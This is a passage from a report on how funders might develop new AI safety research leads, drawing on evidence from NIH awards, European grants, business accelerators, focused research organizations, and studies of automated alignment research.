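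| ERC Starting Grant | 2 to 7 years after the doctorate | 5 years | Up to €1.5 million |
| Emmy Noether | Early-career, after the doctorate | 6 years | Money for a group |
| Max Planck research group | Early-career, after the doctorate | 5 years or more | Money for a group and a place at an institute |

### Why winners' success rates mislead

Funders give these awards to the applicants who seem most likely to succeed. If the reviewers judge well, the winners would have done better than the other applicants even without the award. A high success rate among winners may therefore show that the funder is good at spotting talent rather than developing it.

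Comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it largely removes this problem. Suppose a funder scores 200 applicants and has money for 40. The last few winners and the first few applicants to miss out have almost the same scores, and a different reviewer could have reversed their results. If the two groups later do very differently, the award is the most likely reason.

| Applicants | Number | Leading a group after five years | Share |
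|---|---|---|---|
| All winners | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All others | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| The 10 lowest-scoring winners | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| The 10 highest-scoring others | 10 | 5 | 50% |

In this invented example, award winners are 45 percentage points more likely than other applicants to lead a group. Among applicants who scored near the award cutoff, the gap is 10 points, so most of the 45-point gap came from differences between applicants that existed before anyone received money.

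The method needs far more than ten people on each side of the line, because one person changing jobs would close the gap or double it. A researcher would need nearly 400 people on each side to reliably detect a real difference between 50 and 60 percent. The result applies only to applicants near the line. A grant might do nothing for the top candidate, who has three other offers, and a great deal for someone the reviewers ranked 90th. Many unsuccessful applicants also find money elsewhere, so the comparison measures what this award adds beyond their next-best option.

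Schmidt and colleagues' comparison is better than one without any unsuccessful applicants, but it doesn't compare applicants just above and just below the funding line. The stronger of their two unsuccessful groups includes everyone whose proposal reached discussion, and some of these applicants scored well below the winners. They also counted anyone who failed once and won later as a winner. Resubmitted proposals made up 39.6 percent of NCI's K99/R00 awards, so this rule removed many of the most persistent people from the unsuccessful group and made it look worse. Even so, the two unsuccessful groups differed by only 8 percentage points, while the winners were 34 points ahead of the stronger one. The award probably accounts for some of that 34-point gap, partly because the R00 helps its holder get a faculty post.

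### What happened to people near the line

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011). They studied successful and unsuccessful applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000 and estimated that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20 percent. This benefit is modest, and much smaller than a list of distinguished former fellows would suggest. The fellowships paid for work in a mentor's laboratory and the study measured publications, so it doesn't show whether fellows were more likely to go on to lead research.

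*The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), a Dutch study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, addressed that question more directly. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to attract more success. The study examined review scores for grants to recent doctoral graduates. Over the next eight years, applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners had achieved more with the first grant. Winning itself seemed to be an advantage, and part of the gap arose because applicants who missed out applied for the next grant less often.

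Tinkle and colleagues cite this study as a reason to be cautious about their own results. If early money attracts later money, many researchers of similar ability might do as well as the Early Independence holders with funding.

The Dutch result raises a concern for programs that want more leads, because a grant that mainly helps its holder win the next one changes who leads a group but may not change how many groups exist. Universities have a limited number of faculty posts, so appointing one person often means rejecting another. None of the studies here measured how an award affected the candidates who later competed with its winners for jobs and lost.

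Scientists who narrowly miss a grant can also do well. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) compared nearly 1,200 junior scientists whose applications for NIH R01 grants had scored just above or just below the funding threshold. Narrowly missing out raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. But the near-miss applicants who stayed later wrote highly cited papers at a higher rate than the narrow winners.

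The near-miss group may have done better because the setback drove out its weaker researchers. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the weakest narrow winners from the comparison until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near-miss group still did better, so the departure of weaker researchers is less likely to be the whole explanation, though the test can't show what the people who left would have done. The result doesn't justify a funder turning people down to toughen them up, since the setback harmed the researchers who left, and they don't appear among the later successes.

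The Dutch and American studies differ on how well applicants did after narrowly missing an award, partly because one measured later funding and the other measured publications. Both found that a narrow rejection discourages capable people from trying again. NCI funded 35.9 percent of resubmitted K99/R00 proposals, compared with an average of 20.8 percent for all proposals. People who resubmit are probably stronger or more determined than those who don't, but a funder can at least easily tell the ten rejected applicants closest to the cutoff how close they were. The Alignment Project gave no such feedback, so the applicant ranked 61st could not tell that they had nearly won.

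### Time to fail

In *Incentives and creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso asked whether the terms of funding affect what people attempt. They compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. HHMI funds people more than projects and tolerates early failure. According to an NIH evaluation of another award, HHMI reappointed 80 percent of its investigators after five years, and they usually stayed for about 15 years.

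The HHMI investigators produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent as expected from the comparison group. They also had more flops and moved into new topics more often. This fits the idea that long funding encourages people to take risks. But HHMI also gave its investigators more money and prestige, and it chose them for their originality. Azoulay and colleagues matched the groups on their earlier records, though HHMI may still have seen something in its candidates that those records don't show.

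HHMI investigators were established scientists with laboratories, so the study is at best an indirect precedent for new leads. An experienced researcher who has five years to fail will probably notice a dead end after a year, but a first-time lead may need someone to point it out. Still, one Early Independence holder wrote that much of the original proposal had proved "difficult, wrong, or not worth doing" and that being able to fail had been instrumental to their current work.

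As a compromise, the MATS Residency could keep its 12-week reviews for advice and decide funding only once a year. Reviewers could then tell a resident in the third month that an experiment looks hopeless without making the resident worry about next month's salary.

### Leaving the mentor's topic

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), a study of nearly 40,000 scientists by Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi, suggests that what a mentor teaches matters a great deal. The study compared students whose mentors won scientific prizes after training them with students whose mentors had similar records and reputations but no later prize. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves or reach comparable distinction. They did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

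This fits Hoogland's path after MATS and supports using topic overlap to measure independence. It also suggests Shimi was wrong to see a specialist mentor mainly as a source of narrow assumptions, since the strongest students in the data had both a remarkable mentor and questions of their own.

The study can't show that a weaker student would benefit from leaving, because researchers who leave may already have better ideas, more confidence or a better job. K99/R00 holders who stayed at the same institution took longer to win a major grant, but this finding has the same weakness, since some may have stayed because they had no other offers. A program should probably make it easy for fellows to leave a mentor's topic, but not push out those who have nowhere better to go.

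### What carries over to AI safety

The NIH awards work partly because host universities provide a new lead with a post, a laboratory, a finance office and a steady supply of students who want to join a group. Few AI safety organizations can offer all of that. The $350,000 a year that an Early Independence holder can receive would also cover just over six months of the lower budget calculated earlier for a three-person AI safety group. An AI safety funder that copied the size of these awards would mostly create solo researchers.

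Award holders have also had much more training than most people who finish an AI safety fellowship. The Early Independence Award lets people skip a postdoc, but they have all finished a doctorate or clinical training, and their university has chosen them for one of the two applications it may submit. Their success is a good argument for giving a strong new PhD independence at once. It is very little evidence about whether someone with a bachelor's degree and ten weeks at MATS is ready, though some of these people may be.

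Peer review does not transfer easily to AI safety. NCI's reviewers score the candidate, the career plan, the research plan, the mentor and the institution separately. Schmidt and colleagues found that the research plan score correlated most strongly with the overall score (0.78, compared with 0.65 for the candidate score). Cancer researchers broadly agree on what makes a good plan, but AI safety researchers disagree even about which problems matter, so a panel that puts most weight on the plan may choose applicants whose agenda it already shares. For first-time leads, it might be wiser to give more weight to how applicants responded when their earlier ideas failed.

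The two-phase structure of the K99/R00 would be easier to adopt. A funder could pay a fellow for a year under a mentor and promise two more years of money for a small group, on condition that a host agrees in writing to let the fellow choose the questions, control the budget and hire. The fellow could then negotiate with hosts from a much stronger position than someone with only a good reference. Founders would need another route, such as approval of a new organization by an independent panel, because an established host may not want them or they may not want a host. NIH's first-year visit would also be worth copying. A funder could talk to the lead and the host separately and ask each who chose the last project.

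A five-year award is a harder choice for AI safety funders. Academic careers move slowly, and the Early Independence holders who won another NIH grant took nearly four years on average to do so. A funder that judges a new lead after 12 months will mostly be judging the first project. But people who expect very capable AI within a few years are reluctant to commit money for five years, and a research question about current systems may be out of date after two generations of models. A funder could commit to supporting the person for three years or more and let them change the question without asking permission.

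The same kind of award could add more leads in AI safety than it does in biology if AI safety funders have more money than experienced people to give it to, as Resolution suggested. A new lead who can hire and supervise others would then be less likely than a new professor to take a place from someone else.

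## What founder funding outside AI safety shows

Academic awards mostly go to people who already have a research record and want their own laboratory. Investors and philanthropists also pay people to start new organizations, as AI safety founders have to. Some choose a capable person and let them work out the plan later, while others pay a team to build one particular thing and then stop.

### Funding a person before there is a plan

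Entrepreneur First brings together people who have neither a company nor a co-founder. Emergent Ventures makes grants to people with ambitious ideas, and the Thiel Fellowship pays young people to build something instead of attending university. Activate is a non-profit for scientists and engineers who want to turn their research into a company. It is probably the closest match to AI safety programs, because its fellows have to learn to lead an organization while they are still researchers.

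UW–Madison's *The Activate Fellowship for Entrepreneurial Scientists and Engineers* lists a stipend of $100,000 a year for two years, $100,000 for research, and access to at least $75,000 more. Activate takes no share of fellows' companies. According to Activate (2023), fellows also get business training, advisers, research facilities, and time to explore and change course before they settle on a plan.

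Activate's *A Fellowship with Proven Impact and No Limits* gives an acceptance rate of 7.24 percent for the first 249 fellows. Activate now counts 353 fellows and 281 companies, and reports that the fellows have raised $6.5 billion and created 3,000 jobs, or about $23 million and 11 jobs per company. Many fellows therefore probably direct other people's work, though a few large employers could account for most of the jobs. The funding may be just as concentrated. Activate's *2025 annual impact report* (2026) put the total at $5.5 billion in March 2026, and one or two very large investments could explain much of the increase since then.

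When Activate had 249 fellows, their companies had raised $3.2 billion but earned only a little over $70 million in revenue. New hardware takes years to reach the market, so the low revenue isn't surprising, but it means the $3.2 billion mostly measures what investors expect. Activate also claims that the companies "simply wouldn't exist" without it, but it picks about one applicant in 14, so some of its fellows would surely have found another way to start.

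### Funding a team to build one thing

A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit team that builds one scientific tool or dataset that neither a university laboratory nor a company would produce. Adam Marblestone developed the idea with a group that included two doctoral students, Andrew Payne and Sam Rodriques, according to MIT. In 2021 he and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research to launch such organizations. FROs usually have 10 to 30 full-time staff and a budget of $20 million to $50 million, and run for three to seven years, according to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*.

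Convergent finds projects partly by asking scientists which missing tools hold back their fields. It also ran an open call with ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five got a six-month residency to develop their plans. Those plans included hardware for governing AI. ARIA's *Introducing two new UK FROs* (2026) announces Echo Labs and Meridial. If both came out of that residency, about one in 50 applications led to an organization.

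Convergent had launched ten focused research organizations (FROs) by the time the Federation of American Scientists interviewed Marblestone and Rodriques for *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. Marblestone lists results including a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, and a large map of how drugs interact with their targets. These are a founder's claims about his own projects, but another laboratory can at least check the cost of processing a sample.

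Convergent first set fixed numerical milestones, like those in contracts from DARPA, the US defense research agency. Teams could rarely forecast the right milestones years ahead, so they now keep one long-term aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year, and set points at which they may abandon the project. Marblestone and Gamick also recommend executive coaches and early hires from industry.

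An FRO is an expensive way to produce research leads. At the lower budget calculated earlier, even $20 million would pay for about 20 three-person AI safety groups, each with its own lead. The format also suits few research agendas. Marblestone tells founders to say exactly what they will build, rather than just propose to "investigate a question". A team could found an FRO to build tamper-proof monitoring hardware for AI chips, but a researcher studying how models come to have goals would have no product to propose.

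Other organizations invest more in the people who run research. Speculative Technologies trains people to lead research programs. Astera, a private research institute, has a residency. Its *Program Update* says Astera is refocusing the residency on people and ideas that match its long-term commitments and in-house expertise. Residents should get better-informed support as a result, but it will be harder to get in with a question that nobody at Astera understands.

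### What happened at Forest Neurotech

Forest Neurotech is an FRO whose leaders have already moved on. Its founders, who included Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, wanted to build an ultrasound device that could reach deep into the brain with minimal surgery. Researchers would use it to develop treatments for conditions ranging from seizures to severe depression. Convergent Research said Forest would share its tools and discoveries with other scientists.

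Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, committed $14 million to Forest Neurotech, according to Jotup's *Convergent Research Announces Major New Funding Commitment to Forest Neurotech*. The midpoints of Convergent's usual ranges are $35 million, 20 people and five years, or $350,000 per person per year. At that rate, Schmidt's money would support ten people for four years. Forest saved months of work by using an existing ultrasound chip from Butterfly Network. Marblestone lists new brain interfaces in human studies among the early results of FROs, which presumably refers to Forest.

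Forest had spent a couple of years building ultrasound-based interfaces by January 2026, when Core Memory published *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. By then, Norman and Aflalo had co-founded Merge Labs, which also develops brain interfaces. OpenAI announced its backing in *Investing in Merge Labs*, and Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs* puts the total raised at $252 million, 18 times Schmidt's commitment.

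This counts as a success if the goal is to produce leaders, but Forest's donors were paying for a shared scientific tool. The founders' next jobs don't show whether outside laboratories can now use one. Marblestone and Gamick consider a commercial spin-off one proper way for an FRO to end. Donors who care about public access should therefore agree with the founders at the start on what will stay open if they leave for a company.

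Cultivarium, which has made tools for studying unusual microbes since 2021, has taken a different route. Watertown Bio reports that ARIA and Renaissance Philanthropy chose it for a British program for research contractors. A contractor can keep its team together after the first grant, though its leader may have less say over which problems the team works on.

### Money with and without guidance

None of these organizations can show what its founders would have done otherwise. Economists have better evidence from ordinary businesses.

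Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives new companies about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. The program ranks applicants by judges' scores and normally accepts about 100 per round, so the economists could compare companies on either side of the cutoff. Using data on 3,258 applicants, they found no evidence that the money and office space improved fundraising, staff numbers or survival.

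Two months into the program, companies could compete for a place in its "entrepreneurship school". Founders met for half an hour each month with staff, peers and industry experts to set milestones and account for their progress. They also represented the program at public events and appeared on its website. Staff usually rejected companies that scored below 3.6 in a five-minute pitch, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee could again compare companies near the cutoff. They estimated that the school tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. They found no detectable effect on company survival.

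Only 59 companies attended the school, and removing a single company could make two of the six main results lose statistical significance by the usual thresholds. Investors may also have responded to the publicity rather than to what the founders had learned. Leatherbee sat on the program's advisory board during the research. Still, the study casts some doubt on selecting founders by pitch, because the judges' scores did not predict how companies performed, apart from determining who got into the school.

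*Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) found that money could have a large effect. It evaluated YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition that attracted almost 24,000 applications in 2011. The organizers offered 6,000 applicants a four-day course on writing a business plan, then chose about 480 winners on merit and most of the rest by lottery. The lottery had 1,841 applicants, of whom 729 won. Winners received an average of about $50,000 each, in four installments tied to basic milestones.

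The winners' figures below add McKenzie's estimated effect to the result for applicants who lost the lottery.

| Outcome | Lost the lottery | Won the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| New business running after 3 years | 54% | 91% |
| New business with 10 or more workers after 3 years | 11% | 34% |
| Existing business with 10 or more workers after 3 years | 17% | 38% |
| New business running after 5 years | 53% | 77% |
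| New business with 10 or more workers after 5 years | 12% | 23% |
| Existing business with 10 or more workers after 5 years | 15% | 28% |

The gaps narrowed by the fifth year, when Nigeria was in a severe recession, but remained large. Winners bought equipment and hired people. They did not end up with more mentors, business contacts or confidence than the others. Most of the data came from the owners, but interviewers who counted workers on site also found more at the winners' businesses.

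The Nigerian money paid for much more work than a similar sum would in AI safety. Recent hires earned about $143 a month, so $50,000 could pay ten of them for almost three years. The same amount of work would cost about $2.7 million at the rate MATS pays fellows during an extension. Other finance was also scarce in Nigeria, where fewer than 3 percent of new applicants who lost the lottery got a formal loan in any year.

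The Chilean and Nigerian results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison groups had different kinds of help. McKenzie also cites a small competition in Ghana that offered training without cash.

| Country | What one group received | What the comparison group received | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Money and office space | Neither | None detected |
| Chile | Money, office space and guidance | Money and office space | More finance and staff |
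| Nigeria | A short course, then money | The short course | Many more firms with 10 or more workers |
| Ghana | Individual training | No individual training | None detected |

Founders plausibly need enough money to hire people and some help using it well. Nobody tested all the combinations in one country, so differences between the economies could also explain the pattern. An AI safety funder could provide half an hour of guidance a month at very little cost compared with a salary.

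A lottery like Nigeria's would be useful in AI safety too. The organizers picked the plans they liked best, then chose at random among the other good ones. UK AISI, which shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, could have chosen 30 on merit and drawn another 30 at random from the remaining 71, if all 71 were good enough to fund. Comparing the 30 lottery winners with the 41 losers would be too small a test to detect a modest effect on how many people led a group three years later. It would probably detect an effect as large as the gap in survival between winners' and losers' new businesses in Nigeria after three years.

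### Research without customers

A company founder who is wrong often finds out quickly, because customers don't buy the product or won't pay what it costs to make. The founder can then change the product or close the company. An AI safety researcher may wait years for evidence that an idea was wrong, and experts may still disagree about what the evidence means.

The trials mainly measured staff, sales and money raised, which limits what an AI safety funder can learn from them. A business that still employs ten people after five years has usually found customers who value its work, while a research group of the same size has found a funder who does. The Chilean school tripled the amount its companies raised, and similar guidance might help safety researchers win more grants without improving their research. A program that counted only grants could therefore look successful while teaching people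 to please funders.

FROs face a milder version of this problem. Marblestone and Gamick found that the usual signs of a start-up's progress, such as growing revenue or another round of investment, did not suit research. They look for users instead, and give each FRO a committee of experts who help its tools reach other scientists. Rodriques warns founders against working in isolation for years just because their funding is secure. He wants them to publish early and talk to funders even when they don't need money, since both bring criticism.

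AI safety groups could copy this by giving an unfinished method to three outside teams and checking six months later whether any of them still used it. That would quickly expose a confusing or unreliable method. It would not show whether the method makes AI safer, because many people can use a test that measures the wrong thing. Theoretical work may have no users for several years, so its funders will depend even more on the judgment of other researchers.

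### Whether one success can pay for many failures

An investor can lose money on most companies and still do well, because the loss on each is limited to the amount invested and one success may return a hundred times that amount. *AI safety undervalues founders* calls for more long shots, which fits this reasoning. The reasoning partly applies to research, because everyone in the field can use a good result and a funder doesn't need to own any of it to benefit.

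But investors can also put more money into the companies that are doing well. Suppose a funder gives 20 new research groups $1 million each. Each group has a 5 percent chance of finding an idea worth $50 million to the funder, but will need a second grant to finish the work. On average, one of the 20 finds such an idea. If the funder recognizes it and renews that group's grant, the first round was a good bargain. If the funder can renew only five grants and chooses no better than chance, the group with the idea has a one in four chance of renewal. The expected value of the first round then falls to $12.5 million, less than the $20 million the funder has already spent.

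A safety agenda can also do harm beyond the loss of its grant, by speeding up the development of dangerous systems or persuading people to trust an unsafe one. If each group in the example also had a 2 percent chance of doing $50 million worth of damage, the total expected harm would be $20 million, as much as all the first grants. And if all 20 agendas are based on the assumption that future AI will resemble today's language models, most of them could fail together.

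The portfolio argument is therefore weaker for research agendas than for companies, and it depends on having reviewers who can tell which agendas deserve more money. The argument works better for developing people, because a failed agenda can still leave the field with a capable lead. Someone who has hired a team, pursued a bad idea and closed the project may choose a better question next time. Funders can also begin with smaller amounts. Marblestone and Gamick want to start some projects with just enough money to tackle the first difficulties before anyone commits to a full focused research organization (FRO).

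Simplex, the group led by the former PIBBSS affiliate Adam Shai, grew in stages like these, though apparently no single funder planned it that way. It was still new when Filan interviewed Shai and his co-founder, Paul Riechers, on Filan's podcast (Filan, 2024, *36*). By August 2025 it had a grant from Astera (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*). Astera, which puts its endowment at over $3 billion, says the Simplex team now leads the safety work in its program on brains and AI (*Research Scientist*, a job advertisement).

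MATS now lists both founders as mentors. If they ever want to pursue a question that Astera does not, it will become clearer how independent they are within the institute.

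## Deciding when a researcher is ready for independence

Adam Shai had more than ten years of research experience when he founded Simplex. Most people who finish an AI safety fellowship have far less, and some of them want to lead their own work immediately. Backing them too early can hurt them and the people they hire, but holding them back can waste years.

### How early independence goes wrong

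New researchers' trouble often starts with their choice of problem, because they tend to pick problems that suit their existing skills and can't yet tell whether the answer would matter. *AGI safety career advice* warns juniors drawn to "conceptual research" to assume it is useless until it leads to code or proofs. A good problem can also be a bad choice for someone working alone. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, an independent engineer writes that a group at Google or OpenAI can make such work outdated within weeks, and recommends small, feasible projects.

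People who work alone also hear little criticism. In *Research Without Permission*, a newcomer recalls that "without critique, it's hard to know" whether an idea is any good. The newcomer got specific, useful objections by posting in online AI communities, but strangers seldom follow a project for months. The field as a whole may have a similar problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes young researchers who train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the AI safety community.

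Researchers who get less criticism take longer to find their mistakes. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan) estimates that testing an idea could easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising it is. At that rate, a solo researcher might finish two tests in a year, while someone who proposes an idea to a mentor every week gets about 50 judgments. Mentors can be wrong, so 50 judgments teach less than 50 experiments would, but they still give the researcher a lot of practice. Gleave and colleagues think working alone may be only a modest disadvantage in fields with quick experiments, such as interpretability. The disadvantage is much larger where results come slowly or are hard to interpret.

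Suppose an independent researcher with a 12-month grant discovers in month eight that a central assumption is false. The next application is due, but there is no paper to support it, and few people know the researcher's work well enough to write a reference. A year on a good team would probably have provided a reference, better skills and a share in a publication. Even with mentors, three of the 18 fellows who answered MATS's follow-up after its 2024 extension had no job.

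If the researcher has hired someone, that person loses the year too, and may have learned bad habits from a lead who was still learning. Senior researchers may have to spend scarce time rescuing the project. A funder who has seen several such failures may demand a longer track record from the next unusual applicant. The last two effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them.

| Harm | Early sign |
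|---|---|
| Weak choice of problem | After a month, the researcher can't say what result would change anyone's plans |
| Little criticism | Nobody has seriously disagreed with the plan in six weeks |
| Slow discovery of error | The experiment most likely to sink the idea keeps moving later in the schedule |
| No publishable record | By month four, there is no result or draft that a colleague could check |
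| Money running out | Less than six months' pay remains and no application is under way |
| Lost apprenticeship | The researcher can't name a skill that has improved since the start |
| Juniors led badly | The junior can't explain why their task matters, or asks other people what to do next |
| Senior reviewers overused | Requests for comments turn into requests to fix the project |
| Funders grown wary | Progress reports list activities instead of findings |

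### What researchers and funders report

Independent research can go badly even for someone who enjoys it. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes how a researcher with a two-month grant spent a week or two on an open problem in each of several areas. The researcher called the freedom "truly living the dream" and found it easier to contribute than expected, but struggled to decide what to work on and when to switch. Coding took less time than planned, but choosing the next step and writing up took much more. A desk in a shared office helped a lot in the second month. The researcher then applied unsuccessfully to Lightspeed and signed up to deliver food while looking for another grant, but still encourages others to try independent research for two months.

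*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes the least successful attempt among these accounts, which lasted four years. The researcher reports having nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, with help from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. The researcher urges others to stay in the field and says that nobody "except myself" should have acted differently.

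Others have fewer regrets. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is mostly about "flailing around unsure of what to do", but the researcher learned from the mistakes and eventually found suitable work. The researcher spent part of that year at MATS, so did not work alone throughout. In *Some advice on independent research*, a doctoral student who had done independent research on the side for about a year, and had a doctorate to return to, reports great experiences but warns that results vary widely and that a bad experience can discourage people.

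Four accounts can't show how often early independence works, and people who leave quietly may never write one. Both the two-month researcher and the one who left had money troubles, which tells us little about their judgment. Two months is also too short to find out that a promising question was the wrong one.

Funders' views are just as mixed. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth's independent research that four fund managers gave the highest possible score. In explaining a grant for a master's degree, however, the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) judged the degree less risky and less of a personal strain than independent research, because universities offer more social support and mental health safeguards. It acknowledged that the student might get less alignment-relevant mentoring than fellows in a MATS extension.

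The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its departing head explains that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, had been legally complex and taken disproportionate time. The managers also wanted to do other work, and other funders had entered the field. None of these reasons implies that the independent researchers had done badly.

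EA Funds, which housed the old fund, has started a Transformative AI Fund that still accepts individual applicants. It reports that the old fund made over 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of less than $43,000 each. Many of these grants could have funded a first attempt at independent work, but few could have paid for both a lead and an employee.

### The case for starting early

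EA Funds worries that applicants who wait too long for money will choose safer options, such as a PhD or a secure job. Gleave and colleagues regard a PhD as the best default for a future research lead. They estimate that the necessary skills take about five years to develop, and admit that spending this long looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform society within five years. If that transformation is ten years away, a researcher would still have about five years to lead research.

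Waiting also helps only if people practice choosing questions while they wait. Gleave and colleagues point out that managers in industry often set research agendas from the top, so a contributor may spend years executing other people's ideas. Someone whose strengths lie outside engineering may not even execute those ideas well. In *Lessons from my time in effective altruism*, a former research engineer recalls finding debugging and scaling up experiments unexciting and being much more productive at philosophical work on AI safety. A program that required everyone to excel at engineering first could lose such people.

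Some leads have started with little formal experience. Hobbhahn was still finishing his doctorate when he took part in MATS, and within months he was running Apollo Research. Wentworth, an independent researcher, is a weaker example because by 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund already credited him with a large body of influential work.

Apprenticeship may also be unavailable. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* says there aren't enough mentors and suggests asking a less well-known academic, or even someone from another field who can help with strategy. Its author submitted a first paper outside their expertise, expecting rejection, and the rejection came with valuable feedback. A failed year with an employee is a much bigger loss than a rejected paper, however. In studies of scientists who narrowly missed a grant, some gave up, but those who stayed could do very well.

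The decision depends largely on what else the fellow could do. A fellow with an offer from an excellent team gives up much more by going alone than one with no offer. For a fellow with no offer, a small grant might be the only way to find out whether they can lead, though it is probably better for them to wait before hiring anyone.

### Whether faster AI makes leads more urgent

AI systems are taking over more of the work of running experiments, which could make it worthwhile to promote leads sooner. In March, Africa (2026) predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, but that judgment about research directions would remain largely human for at least 18 months. As AI takes over more of the execution, choosing what to work on becomes more valuable, so Africa wants funders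 to invest in people with good research taste instead of extra people to implement ideas. Employers told Teichman that automation was also raising the standard that human researchers had to meet.

AI agents can now carry out parts of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it with about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and used the score to improve their next attempt. They could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

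Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, AI agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20 percent for ideas from six human researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. The comparison also favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. In addition, the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be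 too high.

Another result, from Chen and colleagues, complicates Africa's argument. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so a human lead's choice of direction made no detectable difference within a well-defined task. Humans had still decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them, and the study doesn't cover problems without a reliable measure, where a bad choice is harder to notice. A researcher who can find an important failure that nobody knows how to measure should therefore remain useful for longer than one whose agenda consists of raising benchmark scores, who may soon have little to lead.

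AI models are not as good at judging whole research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by a model, then tested whether other models could predict the researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for experienced researchers. The benchmark includes only pairs where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. When researchers first rated proposals for the same question, their preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time.

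Safety research could also fall behind the rest of AI research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research into making AI more capable will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because that work has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering. This would make the need for good safety leads more urgent. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a model that its author considers highly uncertain.

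The same pace of change may shorten the useful life of a two-year program. Africa's 18 months end in September 2027, when someone who joins the MATS Residency in early 2027 will have been there for well under a year. Africa also admits that sudden progress in reasoning could bring AI research taste sooner than expected. Some of the evidence Africa used has already dated. The best model had solved 37.5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in March. By September, Epoch AI had declared a corrected version of the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

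Programs could respond by testing candidates sooner. Even on short timelines, a three-month trial delays a capable lead very little.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Ask for evidence of judgment before funding anyone. Gleave and colleagues suggest asking independent researchers whether they have most of the skills the project needs, a research record and experience of working well without much supervision, and who will give them feedback. A program could also ask for a question the former mentor is not working on, and an account of a project the candidate changed or ended. At least one experienced critic should promise an hour every other week, which Gleave and colleagues consider the minimum most people need. That is only 26 hours a year.

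2. Run a three-month trial with one junior collaborator. At MATS's extension rates for pay and computing, this would cost $94,080, the same as a six-month extension for one fellow. The candidate doesn't have to be senior to be useful to the junior. A team leader told 80,000 Hours that people who had joined the team in the last six months could often mentor newcomers well. The program should employ the junior itself and speak to them without the candidate present, so that they can complain safely.

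3. Get an outside review every three months. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) planned something similar for one independent researcher, whose work staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to assess. Two reviewers, one of them from outside the candidate's specialty, could score the work separately, discuss it and score it again. In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion combined with counting only confident judgments raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent. A reviewer who remains unsure should say so, and the program should give that score little weight. At three hours per reviewer, four reviews would take 24 hours a year.

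4. Agree on conditions for stopping before the work starts. They should name a result, a date and the person who decides. The MATS Residency already asks founders for something like this. Ending a project doesn't have to end the candidate's independence. A careful failure may justify a second project, but if the candidate repeats an avoidable mistake, it is probably time to return to a team.

5. Arrange a way back. The program could set aside three months' pay for both people and ask a suitable team to interview the candidate if the work ends. MATS will give residents four to eight weeks of light support after they finish, which may be too short for a job search. Reviewers can write references that describe how the candidate handled failure.

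### Two candidates

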